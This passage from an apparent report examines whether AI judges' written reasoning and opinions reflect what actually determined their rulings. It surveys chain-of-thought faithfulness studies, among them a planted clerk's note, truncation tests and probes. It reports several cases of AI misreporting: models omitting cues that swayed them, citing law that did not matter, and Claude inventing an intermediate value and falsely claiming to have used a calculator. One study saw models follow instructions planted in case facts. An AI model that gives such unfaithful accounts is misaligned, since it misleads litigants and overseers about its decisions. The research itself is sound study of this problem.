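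The rate could be higher or lower in court. A quiz question usually has a correct answer, and the planted cue has to pull the model away from it. In a close legal case, both sides have respectable arguments, so a weaker influence might be enough to change the ruling, and the resulting opinion would look less strained. AI judges have also learned the style of opinions from real ones, which rarely discuss a clerk's advice, so they may leave such advice out simply to match that style.

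However, a model answering a quiz may reasonably treat a professor's view as evidence. A court can tell its AI judge that private recommendations are improper and that it must report any it finds. The models Young tested disclosed answers obtained through unauthorised access most often, which suggests that they may be more likely to disclose an influence when it looks like misconduct. But that result comes from the models' reasoning text, and an AI judge would still have to include the disclosure in its published opinion.

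Legal files also make it harder to decide what counts as a cue. A professor's published reading of the statute may properly persuade a judge, but the same professor's private email about the case should not. Omitting a treatise that changed the ruling still makes the opinion incomplete, but it is less serious than omitting a secret recommendation. Researchers have run swap tests on legal cases, though many of those tests measure whether the cited law affected the ruling.

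A court could measure its own system's acknowledgment rate by running the 100-file test on that system, including its document-retrieval software. It would need to score the published opinions separately from the reasoning text, and to distinguish dismissive mentions of the note from admissions that the note mattered. It would also have to repeat the test whenever it replaced the model. Newer DeepSeek and Qwen models acknowledged more cues than older ones in Young's study, but OpenAI's disclosures about Astra show that a newer model can also reveal less.

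## Whether the answer is settled before the reasons are written

If the clerk's note settles the deposit case before the AI judge writes any reasoning, that reasoning cannot have changed the outcome. Researchers can look for this without planting a cue. They stop a model partway through its reasoning text, or examine its internal activity as it writes, and check which answer it favours at that point.

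### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced the basic tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Their model answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections, usually after writing about four sentences of reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after a given sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after four, the last three made no difference to its choice.

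*LIFT* (2025) expresses this test as a formula. For step *i* in a reasoning text of *n* steps, the effect of that step and everything after it is:

log *p*(answer | question, steps 1 to *n*) − log *p*(answer | question, steps 1 to *i* − 1)

Suppose the landlord has a 90% chance of winning after the AI judge's full reasoning text. If the chance is already 88% just before the passage on the exception, the difference in natural log probability is about 0.02, so that passage and the rest of the text hardly mattered. If the chance is only 30% at that point, the difference is about 1.10.

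In a second test, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue from there. One problem asked what share of people own at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those own four or more. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% and chose 4.67% from the list instead of the correct 7.2%, so it was clearly using its written steps.

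The results differed widely between collections. The middle columns below give the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where a cut or mistake could fall.

| Questions | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy gained from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 15.3 |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 1.0 |
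| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 12% | 21% | 3.8 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 2% | 7% | 0.8 |

The logic questions are probably the closest to legal reasoning. On these questions, the written steps often changed the model's answer but barely improved its accuracy. An AI judge's written reasoning could likewise affect its rulings without improving them.

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether something other than the content of the reasoning improved accuracy. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, so the choice of words probably didn't carry hidden information. Replacing it with rows of dots brought no improvement, so extra computing time alone didn't help. On seven of the eight collections, the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, relied on its reasoning less than a 13-billion-parameter model did, perhaps because it could answer more questions without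 reasoning.

An answer that survives an inserted mistake is hard to interpret, because the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it without comment. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates a triangle's longest side as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the error. Cutting the reasoning short avoids this problem, but length limits can also distort results. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), reasoning at first seemed to make a model less likely to settle on a wrong answer. But 31 of the 35 reasoning runs without an answer had reached the 1,024-token limit, and the apparent benefit disappeared when the researcher raised the limit to 4,096.

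An early answer also doesn't prove that the reasons are false, since the AI judge might decide for the landlord because of the exception and then write out the argument. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, a forum post, reports a similar objection, that written reasoning can be faithful even if the answer doesn't come only from it. A cut can show that the AI judge settled early, but a swap test is needed to find out whether the exception or the clerk's note was responsible.

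### Reading the answer from internal activity

As a model processes text, it produces numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that predicts the model's eventual answer from these numbers. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with two other methods on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. One method stopped the model's reasoning partway and forced it to answer. The other gave the same partial text to a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether the text indicated an answer yet.

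On general-knowledge questions from MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while the outside reader could identify the answer only later. The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose through the text, with zero meaning they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

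When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe showed over 90% confidence in one option before the model had written any reasoning. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe showed about 90% confidence in one answer until the model's reasoning reached the differences between Python 2 and Python 3. Then both its text and its internal answer changed.

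Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, report that models trained to follow instructions often determine their answer before writing any reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models a hint favouring one option and found that probes could predict, before the reasoning began, whether a model would rationalize the hinted answer.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step, they estimated whether the model had internally settled on the correct answer and checked whether the text had stated it. The two matched on 61.9% of steps on average. The other steps were not necessarily false, since a writer who knows the conclusion may reasonably explain it before stating it. The match rate also depended heavily on the task, ranging from 91.4%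 for one model on simple logic to 4.4% for another on a planning problem.

Their method needs a known correct answer, which a disputed legal case may not have. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) distinguishes the correct answer, the answer the model eventually gives, and the answer it currently prefers. For an AI judge, the last of these is the one to track. With two possible winners, the preference at any point in the text is:

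log *p*(landlord | text so far) − log *p*(tenant | text so far)

A positive number means the AI judge is leaning towards the landlord. If the number is positive before the reasoning starts and stays positive throughout, the reasoning never changed which side the judge preferred, though it may have strengthened that preference.

A preference that researchers can detect early may still change. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tests models on arithmetic problems and counts an answer as settled only if the model gives it correctly at every later point where its reasoning is cut off. By that definition, models usually settled near the end of their reasoning. They could often answer correctly straight from the question, but became less able to answer correctly when cut off partway through. A single early reading in favour of the landlord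 would therefore be weak evidence that the AI judge had already settled on its ruling.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer stabilises

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which an answer stabilizes. They cut reasoning texts off after each sentence, forced an answer each time, and recorded the model's confidence. Confidence mostly jumped instead of climbing gradually. For GPT-OSS 20B, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. They call the sentence that produces the largest jump the commitment boundary.

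Google's Gemma 4 26B reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning text, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%. In both, much of the text came too late to have much effect, even though GPT-OSS often went on to express doubts and recheck its work. An AI judge could likewise write a careful paragraph considering the tenant's best argument when that argument no longer had any chance of succeeding.

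The researchers tested this by altering numbers in GPT-OSS's solutions to competition maths problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed the later text, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary and kept everything else, it did so in 95%. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison favours a higher figure for the later text, because those runs still contained an intact solution up to the boundary. The later text also had some effect, since altering half its numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers.

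Scalena and colleagues kept only cases where reasoning substantially improved the answer, and left out questions that the model could answer correctly without it. Their results therefore don't show how often a model settles on an answer before it starts writing. In the cases they kept, the early part of the reasoning helped determine the answer. Models sometimes considered one or more other answers with high confidence before rejecting them, and their reasoning was then more than twice as long as when they went straight to the final answer.

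The evidence is mixed on whether doubt expressed in a model's reasoning shows that its answer is still open. Boppana and colleagues found that reconsiderations, sudden realisations and reversals were about half as common in texts where DeepSeek-R1 was confident throughout. But Scalena and colleagues found that models often kept rechecking after the answer had stabilised. Boppana and colleagues emphasise easy questions as the cause of unnecessary reasoning, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more. A court would have to test the particular model it used.

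### Changing a step without changing the answer

Courts may hope to make an AI judge's reasoning easier to check by having it fill in a checklist before it rules. For the deposit case, the checklist might ask whether the landlord's list was late and whether a bill was outstanding on day 30. If both answers are yes, the landlord wins. If an examiner changes the second answer to "no", an AI judge that relies on the checklist should rule for the tenant.

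Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran this kind of test on 12 open models. The tasks included grading chemistry answers with a marking scheme and checking factual claims with a list of yes-or-no questions. In each task, the intermediate steps determined a single correct result. They measured how often the model's decision matched its own steps, and how often it also matched the steps after they were edited.

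On the fact-checking task, decisions matched the original checklist in about 72% of cases, but matched both the original and the edited version in only about 49%. The average drop was 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. When predicting the output of a short program, the largest Qwen model fell from 74% to 16%, apparently because it could work out the output from the program itself, without the steps it had written.

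Sometimes a model has good reason to ignore an edit. If the file shows a bill on day 32, an AI judge should doubt a checklist that says no bill was outstanding on day 30. But an AI judge that goes back to the file isn't basing its ruling on the checklist, even if the two normally agree. Telling the models that someone might have edited the steps, and that the edited version took priority, produced small and inconsistent improvements.

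Other failures came from trouble applying the steps. When the models only had to pass the checklist to a separate tool that calculated the result, the drop shrank to less than three points in most set-ups. The Qwen models also ran with their separate reasoning mode turned off, so newer reasoning models might do better.

Edits that introduced an error generally changed the decision more reliably than edits that corrected one. A human judge reviewing an AI ruling therefore can't assume that correcting one wrong entry in the checklist will change the ruling to match.

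### An intermediate value made to fit the answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a more direct case of reasoning backwards. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a trigonometry problem too hard for it to calculate and suggested the answer was 4. Claude wrote what looked like an ordinary solution, in which a cosine came to 0.8 and the final result was 4.

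The researchers traced how features inside the model influenced one another. They found that Claude had started from the suggested answer, 4, and divided it by 5 to get a cosine of 0.8. In its written solution, Claude reported 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine first and used it to reach the answer.

Claude did no better without the suggestion. It said it had used a calculator, but according to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the research, the trace showed that it had guessed. On an easier problem, its written steps matched what happened inside it.

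An AI judge could invent a finding of fact in the same way. Suppose the exception applies only if the landlord ordered the carpet repair before day 30, and the file doesn't say when the landlord ordered it. An AI judge already inclined to rule for the landlord might find that the order came on day 20, because its argument works only if the date is early enough. The opinion would then present that finding as a reason for the ruling. This trace covers only one problem and an older, lightweight model, so it shows that backwards reasoning can happen but not how common it is.

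### Tasks that need written steps

If a task needs more computation than a model can do before it produces the next token, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later. Its text should therefore contain at least part of the real reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It took maths problems that two Claude models and a Qwen model had failed in all ten attempts, and gave them to the models again with a clue to the answer.

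Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others required steps such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. When a model couldn't use the clue without writing out steps, its text almost always showed those steps or mentioned the clue. METR found only three plausible exceptions in 21,272 runs.

METR's standard was fairly lenient. A model could pass by writing out the clue's calculations while claiming to have seen the numbers in a dream. Under a stricter standard that required models to admit using the clue, they did not do so reliably, even when the clues were complex. But another model, OpenAI's o3, given the text without the clues, correctly flagged 99.3% of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't.

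These results are reassuring about long calculations but much less so about the clerk's note. All the maths problems were too hard for the models, and the difficulty of the clue made the text more revealing. "The landlord should win" is about as simple as a clue can be, so an AI judge can act on it without writing anything down, however difficult the legal question is.

A reader would probably also find the note's influence harder to detect, because an AI judge that follows the clerk's note can still write a good argument from the exception. A model that gets the answer to an impossible maths problem from a clue has no real solution to show, which may be what o3 detected.

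Li and colleagues found some evidence against the idea that difficult tasks make reasoning more informative. The more the written reasoning improved accuracy, the less closely the internal and stated answers matched in time (a correlation of −0.42). But one type of planning problem strongly influenced this result, and a second way of calculating the correlation showed no significant relationship. Written steps can be essential to an answer that appears late in the text, so the finding doesn't contradict METR's.

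### What kind of task a ruling is

A model may have to write down intermediate results for some parts of a legal case, such as calculating interest on several late payments or working out from a long file which of six conditions a landlord met. Its reasoning text on those parts is more likely to contain the calculation it used.

A model choosing a winner can always answer "landlord" or "tenant" immediately, and with only two options it will often be right by chance. METR, by contrast, used problems with whole-number answers because a model couldn't guess them. Posner and Saran's AI judge ruled much the same way without a rationale, so it apparently didn't need to write reasons to reach its usual answer. A routine deposit claim, in which a model recalls one rule and compares two dates, is probably like the easier questions on which Boppana and colleagues found that the answer was already settled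 at the start.

In a close case, the AI judge's initial preference may be weak, so its written reasoning and a clerk's note each have more chance of changing the result. Nearly all the experiments used questions with known answers in maths, science, logic or general knowledge, so they can't show which of the two changes the result more often in court. However, one legal study has taken similar measurements from inside a model.

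An opinion that the AI judge writes after its ruling is further removed from what determined the ruling than the reasoning text is. Cutting the opinion short or inserting mistakes into it would not change the ruling, so an examiner would have to run those tests on the reasoning text and then check whether the opinion reports the steps that affected the ruling. The opinion might instead repeat a polished passage of the reasoning written after the answer had stopped changing.

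A system that drafts an opinion for each side and then chooses between them writes its reasons before it rules. In a landlord-tenant case that the landlord won, an examiner could remove the paragraph on a legal exception from the landlord's draft and see whether the system then chooses the tenant's draft.

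## Whether the ruling depends on the law the opinion cites

The deposit opinion cites the exception for landlords who are still waiting for a contractor's bill. If the AI judge would have ruled for the landlord even without that exception in the statute, the citation gives the tenant a false account of why she lost. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a study of how well models report what they relied on, calls naming a source that did not influence the answer "false attribution" and leaving out one that did an "omission". The deposit opinion could contain both errors if the exception it cites did not affect the ruling and the clerk's note it leaves out did.

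Even outside law, models can be poor at identifying which sources determined their answers. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama-3.1-70B read several documents bearing on a yes-or-no question and had to name the one whose removal would change its decision most. The researchers then removed each document in turn to check. The model had named the right document on only 26% of 200 questions. An AI judge has a similar task when it states which of several statutes and precedents it relied on.

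### Swapping the law and keeping the facts

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) reports the most direct test on legal material, using seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each model read the facts of a case, reasoned step by step, cited a legal authority as the basis for its verdict, and gave the verdict in a fixed format. The researchers then ran the same facts again with an unrelated authority in the question.

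In one example, prison staff read a prisoner's private medical letters without consent. One version of the question is whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The other is whether it violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles should probably find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

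The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs, depending on the model and the task. When the authority changed, their verdicts changed far less consistently. The table gives the range across models for three of the four tasks.

| Task | Original authority and its substitute | Verdict changed, all cases | Verdict changed where the correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
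| European human rights cases | Article 8, then Article 3 | 31.0–58.6% | 21.4–53.3% |
| US Supreme Court cases | Criminal procedure, then economic activity | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| Non-disclosure agreements | Notice of compelled disclosure, then no solicitation | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |

The Supreme Court task is the least like judging. The model reads the start of an opinion and decides whether the case is mainly about a subject such as criminal procedure, so its "verdict" isn't about who should win. In the contract task, it decides whether an agreement contains a particular obligation.

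Larger models did not reliably do better. Llama-3.3-70B changed its verdict in 76.7% of the Supreme Court cases, the highest rate in the study, but in only 40.0% of the human rights cases. A 14-billion-parameter model trained for legal reasoning was no more sensitive overall than the general-purpose models, although the researchers had to reconstruct it from published parts.

### When the verdict should stay the same

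An unchanged verdict can be correct. If the facts violate neither Article 8 nor Article 3, a model should answer "no violation" both times. The percentages for all cases therefore make the models look worse than they are. In the contract task, the correct answers differed in only 12 of the 30 agreements, so a perfect model would have changed its answer 40% of the time. All six models tested on this task changed theirs slightly more often.

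The last column of the table avoids this problem because it covers only cases in which a model that follows the authority has to change its answer. Qwen3-8B changed its answer in 8 of the 12 contracts where it should have. It also changed its answer in 5 of the 18 contracts where the correct answer stayed the same, for 13 changes in all.

Ordinary mistakes may account for part of the shortfall. A model that tries to apply each authority but sometimes misreads a document will also fail to change its answer in some of these cases. If it answers correctly with probability *a*, and its mistakes on the two versions are independent, it will change its answer with this probability:

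*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Qwen3-8B answered 76.7% of the original contract questions correctly, which gives an expected rate of about 64%. Its actual rate was 66.7%, and the other five models were also close to their expected rates. So on contracts, the models behaved much as if they were using the clause in the question but sometimes making mistakes.

The human rights cases are harder to explain in this way. Qwen3-8B answered 88.9% of the Article 8 questions correctly, so it should have changed its verdict in about 80% of the cases where the correct answers differed. It did so in only 48.1%. All five models tested on these cases fell short of their expected rates, as they did on the Supreme Court cases. The calculation is rough, because the accuracy figures come from a different selection of cases and cover only the original authority. But the models would fall short in this way if they tended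 to repeat the same verdict on the same facts, whichever article the question named.

Sadhu and colleagues also reworded the human rights question without changing its meaning, to measure how often a verdict changed for no legal reason. Between 13.8% and 23.3% of verdicts changed. For every model, swapping the articles changed more verdicts than rewording did, so the models were responding to more than the wording.

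Another comparison replaced the real article with a placeholder that had no legal standing. For both Qwen models, this changed more human rights verdicts than the switch to Article 3 did. But this comparison doesn't measure random variation alone, because nobody can violate an article that doesn't exist. A model that found a violation of Article 8 should change its verdict when the placeholder replaces that article.

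### The name of a precedent

The fourth task uses CaseHOLD, a collection of excerpts from US court decisions. Each excerpt cites a precedent, and the model chooses which of five statements correctly describes that precedent's holding. The researchers changed only the precedent's name, replacing it with "Doe v. Roe". This changed only 0% to 21.7% of the models' choices.

These are the lowest figures in the study, but they are weak evidence that the models disregarded the law. The rest of the excerpt may have contained enough information to pick the right holding without the name. In the deposit case, changing "Section 12" to "Section 99" but keeping the text of the exception should not change who wins. A judge who still ruled the same way would be applying the exception and ignoring its number, which is usually what the parties want.

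A precedent's name can also matter because it may identify the court that decided it, and so whether the AI judge has to follow it. An experiment to test this would have to replace a binding decision with one the AI judge is free to reject, in cases where the difference affects the outcome.

### Measurements from inside the models

Sadhu and colleagues also converted each model's internal state into scores for the possible verdicts at the end of every sentence it wrote. They treated a verdict as settled from the first sentence after which the highest-scoring verdict never changed.

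On the human rights cases, the researchers found no model that settled on a verdict before naming the article. This is weak evidence that the article guided the decision, because the test could hardly have detected an earlier decision. The question already contained the article, the models usually repeated it in their first sentence, and the researchers did not check for a verdict until the end of that sentence.

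After the verdict had settled, the models mentioned the article again in 20% to 70% of the human rights cases. The models that did this most often were not the ones whose verdicts depended most on the article. Qwen3-14B did it most often, yet its verdict changed least when the article changed. A long discussion of the exception in the deposit opinion would therefore be weak evidence that the exception mattered more.

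In a separate test on the human rights cases, the models often gave the verdict specified by an instruction planted in the facts.

The study is too small to rank the models. Most figures come from about 30 cases, and the contract figures for differing answers come from 10 to 12 cases. Qwen3-14B's rate of 31.0% on the human rights cases has a 95% confidence interval from 13.8% to 48.3%. All the models were open-weight and most were small, so the strongest commercial models might do better. The prompt told the models to cite an authority, which largely explains why they nearly always did. A court would probably give its AI judge the same instruction, so the high citation rate may carry over to real opinions.

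A more basic difficulty is that replacing Article 8 with Article 3 changes the question as well as the law. In the deposit case, the AI judge always decides whether the landlord or the tenant should win. An examiner could test whether its ruling depends on the exception by changing what the statute provides and keeping that question the same.

### Which facts move the verdict

The deposit opinion cites the exception, which also implies that certain facts mattered, above all that a bill was outstanding on day 30. A ruling that rests on the exception should change if that fact changes.

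According to Sadhu and colleagues, Jambula's FACET (2026) alters the facts of US tort cases, which concern wrongs such as negligence, and checks whether models update the factors they give as reasons for their answers. The models did so for moderately standard factors but not for the most standard ones. A plausible explanation is that models have seen the most standard factors in so many opinions that they list them regardless of the facts. If so, those factors may be the least informative part of an AI judge's opinion about what determined its ruling.

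Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, examined the verdict itself. They hid different combinations of phrases in a case and measured how strongly the model favoured a given verdict each time. With ten phrases per case, there are 1,024 combinations. From these scores, they calculated how much each phrase contributed alone and how much groups of phrases contributed together. In simplified form, the joint effect of two phrases is:

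score with both − score with only the first − score with only the second + score with neither

Suppose the deposit file gives the landlord a score of −1.0 with neither the bill nor the clerk's note visible, 0.0 with only the bill, −0.5 with only the note, and 2.5 with both. The joint effect is 2.5 − 0.0 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 2.0. The bill alone adds 1.0 and the note alone adds 0.5, so most of the 3.5-point increase appears only when both are visible. An opinion that cited the exception and the bill but not the note would describe only part of what raised the score.

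The researchers tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two of them trained for law, on 100 cases from each collection they used. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers classified the phrases as relevant (bearing directly on the verdict), irrelevant, or forbidden (misleading, for example because they described someone else's conduct). A joint effect counted as reliable if it involved at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. Overall, more than half of the effects were unreliable, even though the verdicts could look correct.

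In one case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing a slight injury. Bob then hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. SaulLM, a legal model, correctly chose "assault" for Andy, but only 41.5% of the effects behind this choice were reliable. Bob's shovel made the verdict against Andy more likely, and Charlie's death made it less likely. An opinion could correctly cite the law of assault and describe the axe and the bite without revealing that Bob's actions had affected the verdict's score.

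That percentage adds up effects in both directions, and more than 60% of them cancelled out, so it doesn't measure how likely the verdict was to be wrong. Some of the classifications are also debatable. For example, the experts treated the argument before the attack as irrelevant, but a court might consider it when deciding whether someone had provoked Andy.

The researchers' robbery example shows more directly how a cited law can fail to explain a verdict. Two men followed Andy home at night, held a knife and took his belongings. SaulLM's verdict was robbery when the file described Andy as a judge, but "Not mentioned" when it described him as a volunteer. The verdict was still robbery when he was a lawyer or a police officer, but not when he was a programmer.

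The method counted more than 80% of the effects as reliable in both the judge and the volunteer versions, partly because its scoring rule accepts a combination of the victim's occupation with a relevant phrase such as "belongings". An effect classified as reliable can therefore include an occupational bias. An opinion convicting the men of robbing a judge could cite the right statute and apply it properly to the knife and the stolen goods, even though SaulLM would not have reached that verdict if the victim had been a programmer.

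### Reasons that a lawyer could not follow

A court might hope to avoid false citations by extracting the grounds that determined a ruling directly from the model. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) asked whether lawyers would accept grounds extracted this way. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a model that classifies text but doesn't write opinions, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then used two techniques to pick out the passages that most influenced each prediction.

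The researchers checked these passages in two ways. They gave the model only the selected text to see whether it stayed confident in its prediction, and they removed the selected text to see whether its confidence fell. On scales where higher is better, one technique, MaRC, scored 0.61 on the first check and 0.78 on the second, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for passages chosen at random. The other technique, ISR, scored 0.28 and 0.62, barely better than the random passages on the first check.

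A legal expert then judged whether the passages from ten cases supported a finding of violation and whether they were sufficient to reach one. The passages from ISR failed both tests in nine cases, and those from MaRC failed both in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based" or pieces of dates. Another expert working on the same cases had chosen whole paragraphs or long continuous parts of them, which kept the order of events intact.

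This result has at least two explanations. The model may have relied on patterns in the text that have no legal meaning, or it may have relied on meaningful passages that the techniques cut into unrecognisable fragments. The second explanation has some support, because the expert noticed that key terms sometimes stood just outside the selected words. The ranking of the two techniques also reversed under a different measure of faithfulness, so their good scores don't prove that either one found the real grounds.

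The study shows that a model's apparent grounds can be very different from a lawyer's reasons. A classifier writes no prose that could hide this difference, but a language model that relied on equally strange patterns could still write a polished opinion and cite the correct article.

### Details about the parties

If a ruling rests on the cited law, changing a detail that the law treats as irrelevant should not change the ruling. Hu and colleagues changed such details in Chinese criminal cases, producing 177,100 versions from 1,100 court documents. With the models set to minimise randomness, changing one detail altered the output in more than 15% of documents on average.

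Some of those changes were probably due to chance. To separate chance from bias, the researchers compared sentences within each case and looked for differences that consistently went one way. They found significant bias in 14 of 15 models. The defendant's wealth affected sentences in most of the models. Where the defendant's sex had an effect, women generally received shorter sentences. Rural defendants generally received longer sentences where household registration had an effect.

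Models that predicted the real courts' sentences more accurately also tended to be more biased, perhaps because they had learned the courts' biases along with their sentencing practice. A court that chose the AI judge that best matched past rulings might therefore select for biases that no statute supports.

In a much smaller study, *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested five models, running each version of a case ten times. In an employment discrimination claim, every model awarded more when the employer was a prestigious company. ChatGPT 5 Thinking's average award rose from $13.9 million to $21.8 million, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $24.3 million to $74.5 million. But Gemini's individual awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million, so ten runs give only a rough estimate of its average.

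In the same study, the effect of a defendant's occupation varied by model. DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor a sentence about a year longer than a receptionist's for the same embezzlement. For the three other models that gave usable answers, the two sentences differed by about three months or less. A doctor who steals from patients may have abused a position of trust, which a court could legitimately consider.

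Researchers have found related effects in other legal settings. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), language models playing jurors with particular ideologies responded to a defendant's emotion, remorse and background, though this may partly reflect successful role-play. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) reports that ChatGPT stereotyped people by nationality and favored privileged groups when making immigration decisions.

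Neither Hu and colleagues nor Liu measured whether the models' explanations mentioned the detail that had changed the result. The best evidence on that comes from Arcuschin and colleagues, who compared models' decisions with their stated reasons in hiring, loan and admissions experiments. In hiring, names commonly associated with Black applicants affected five models' decisions, and the models mostly did not acknowledge this.

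In other experiments, models kept closely to the rules. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, gave eight models decisions in healthcare, finance and education with explicit criteria. In one, a mortgage applicant had a credit score of 672 when the rule required 680. They added either a moving story of hardship or a neutral passage of similar length. Across the experiment, approval rates were almost identical with either passage. At an approval rate near 50%, the measured effect would change the rate by about 0.15 percentage points, whereas comparable effects on people would change it by about 15 to 36 points.

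The same models changed their decisions 82.2% of the time when the evidence called for it, for example when the credit score rose to 700. In another test, on immigration cases, the emotional story raised approvals by only 0.8 percentage points. This agrees with Posner and Saran's finding that GPT-4o followed precedent and disregarded how sympathetic a party seemed.

The output form in these experiments asked the models to list any inadmissible facts they had ignored. On average, a claim to have ignored these facts would have been accurate, because the stories had almost no effect on the decisions. Removing that part of the form made no material difference, so the models' adherence to the rules did not depend on writing the list.

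These results may differ from those of the sentencing studies because the law left less to the model's judgment. A required score of 680 determines the answer, while a sentencing range or an award of damages leaves the model to choose a number, and irrelevant details can influence that choice without conflicting with any rule. The kind of detail also matters, since Chun and Elkins tested emotional stories, not ethnicity or wealth. An AI judge might therefore follow the 30-day limit strictly in an ordinary deposit case but still be open to influence when deciding whether a two-day delay was reasonable.

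Even the mortgage example doesn't fully establish that the model used the stated rule. A higher credit score makes a loan more attractive under almost any lending policy, so a model might approve the applicant with 700 because of a general tendency to favor higher scores. A better test of whether the rule affected the decision would be to keep the score at 672 and lower the threshold from 680 to 650.

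### What a citation is evidence of

A correct citation in an AI judge's opinion is good evidence that the model can connect the dispute with the relevant law. It also gives the losing party something to check, and it can help justify the ruling.

Citing a law is weak evidence that the law produced the ruling, because models cite the expected authority almost regardless of whether it made a difference. Suppose a legal exception determines half of an AI judge's rulings for landlords who sent their bills late. The AI judge cites the exception in 98% of those rulings and in 95% of the others. Seeing the citation should then raise a reader's probability that the exception determined the ruling from 50% to only about 51%. A missing citation would be more informative, lowering the probability to about 29%.

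These invented figures assume the reader knows nothing else about the case. If the landlord had no outstanding bill and sent the list on day 90, the statute would allow only one result, and an AI judge that usually follows clear rules would probably have reached it because of the statute. That confidence comes from the clarity of the rule and from evidence about how the model behaves, and the citation adds little to it. In the closer case, where the bill arrived on day 32 and the list on day 34, the opinion will cite the exception whether or not it decided the outcome, and the tenant has more reason to doubt that it did.

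## Whether human judges' written reasons are more accurate

In the 1920s and 1930s, the legal realists, a group of American lawyers and judges, argued that human judges often reach a result first and find legal reasons for it afterwards. If they were right, the reasons in the deposit opinion may be no less accurate than those in many human opinions.

### The hunch and the opinion

Joseph Hutcheson, a serving judge, gave one of the best-known statements of this view in *Judgment Intuitive* (1929), which defended the "hunch" as a proper part of judging. Brożek, in *The Legal Mind*, recounts that Hutcheson left university thinking of a judge's intellect as a "cold logic engine" and came to value intuition only after becoming a judge. *First the Hunch, Then the Law*, an essay by the law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec, reports that Hutcheson quoted with approval Max Radin's earlier description of a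 judge who senses how a case ought to come out and then looks for a legal category to fit it.

In *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930), Jerome Frank argued that powerful, hidden and highly personal prejudices largely determine what judges and juries decide.

A judge who has heard hundreds of deposit disputes may sense at once that the landlord behaved reasonably, because the bill came late and the list followed two days later. The exception then describes what the judge had already noticed. *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (Ralli, 2025) develops this favourable view of intuition, treating good intuition as a skill that repeatedly leads people to the right path. Frank's judge might instead dislike the tenant's manner and cite the same exception.

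In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom tried to settle the dispute between the realists and their opponents by separating how a judge reaches a decision from how the judge justifies it. Legal theorists call these discovery and justification, though they don't all define the terms the same way. A chemist can get an idea from a dream and still test it properly. Similarly, a judge can start from a hunch and adopt it only if the law supports it.

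Under this distinction, an opinion can justify a ruling that began as a hunch. Whether it also accurately explains the ruling depends on whether the judge would have abandoned the hunch if the law hadn't supported it. If the judge would have ruled against the landlord without the statutory exception, the exception helped determine the ruling, even though the hunch came first. If the judge would have found another argument for the landlord, it didn't. Readers can't tell which is true from the opinion alone, so researchers have run experiments that change the law or the parties and keep the rest of the case the same.

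### One legal question and two defendants

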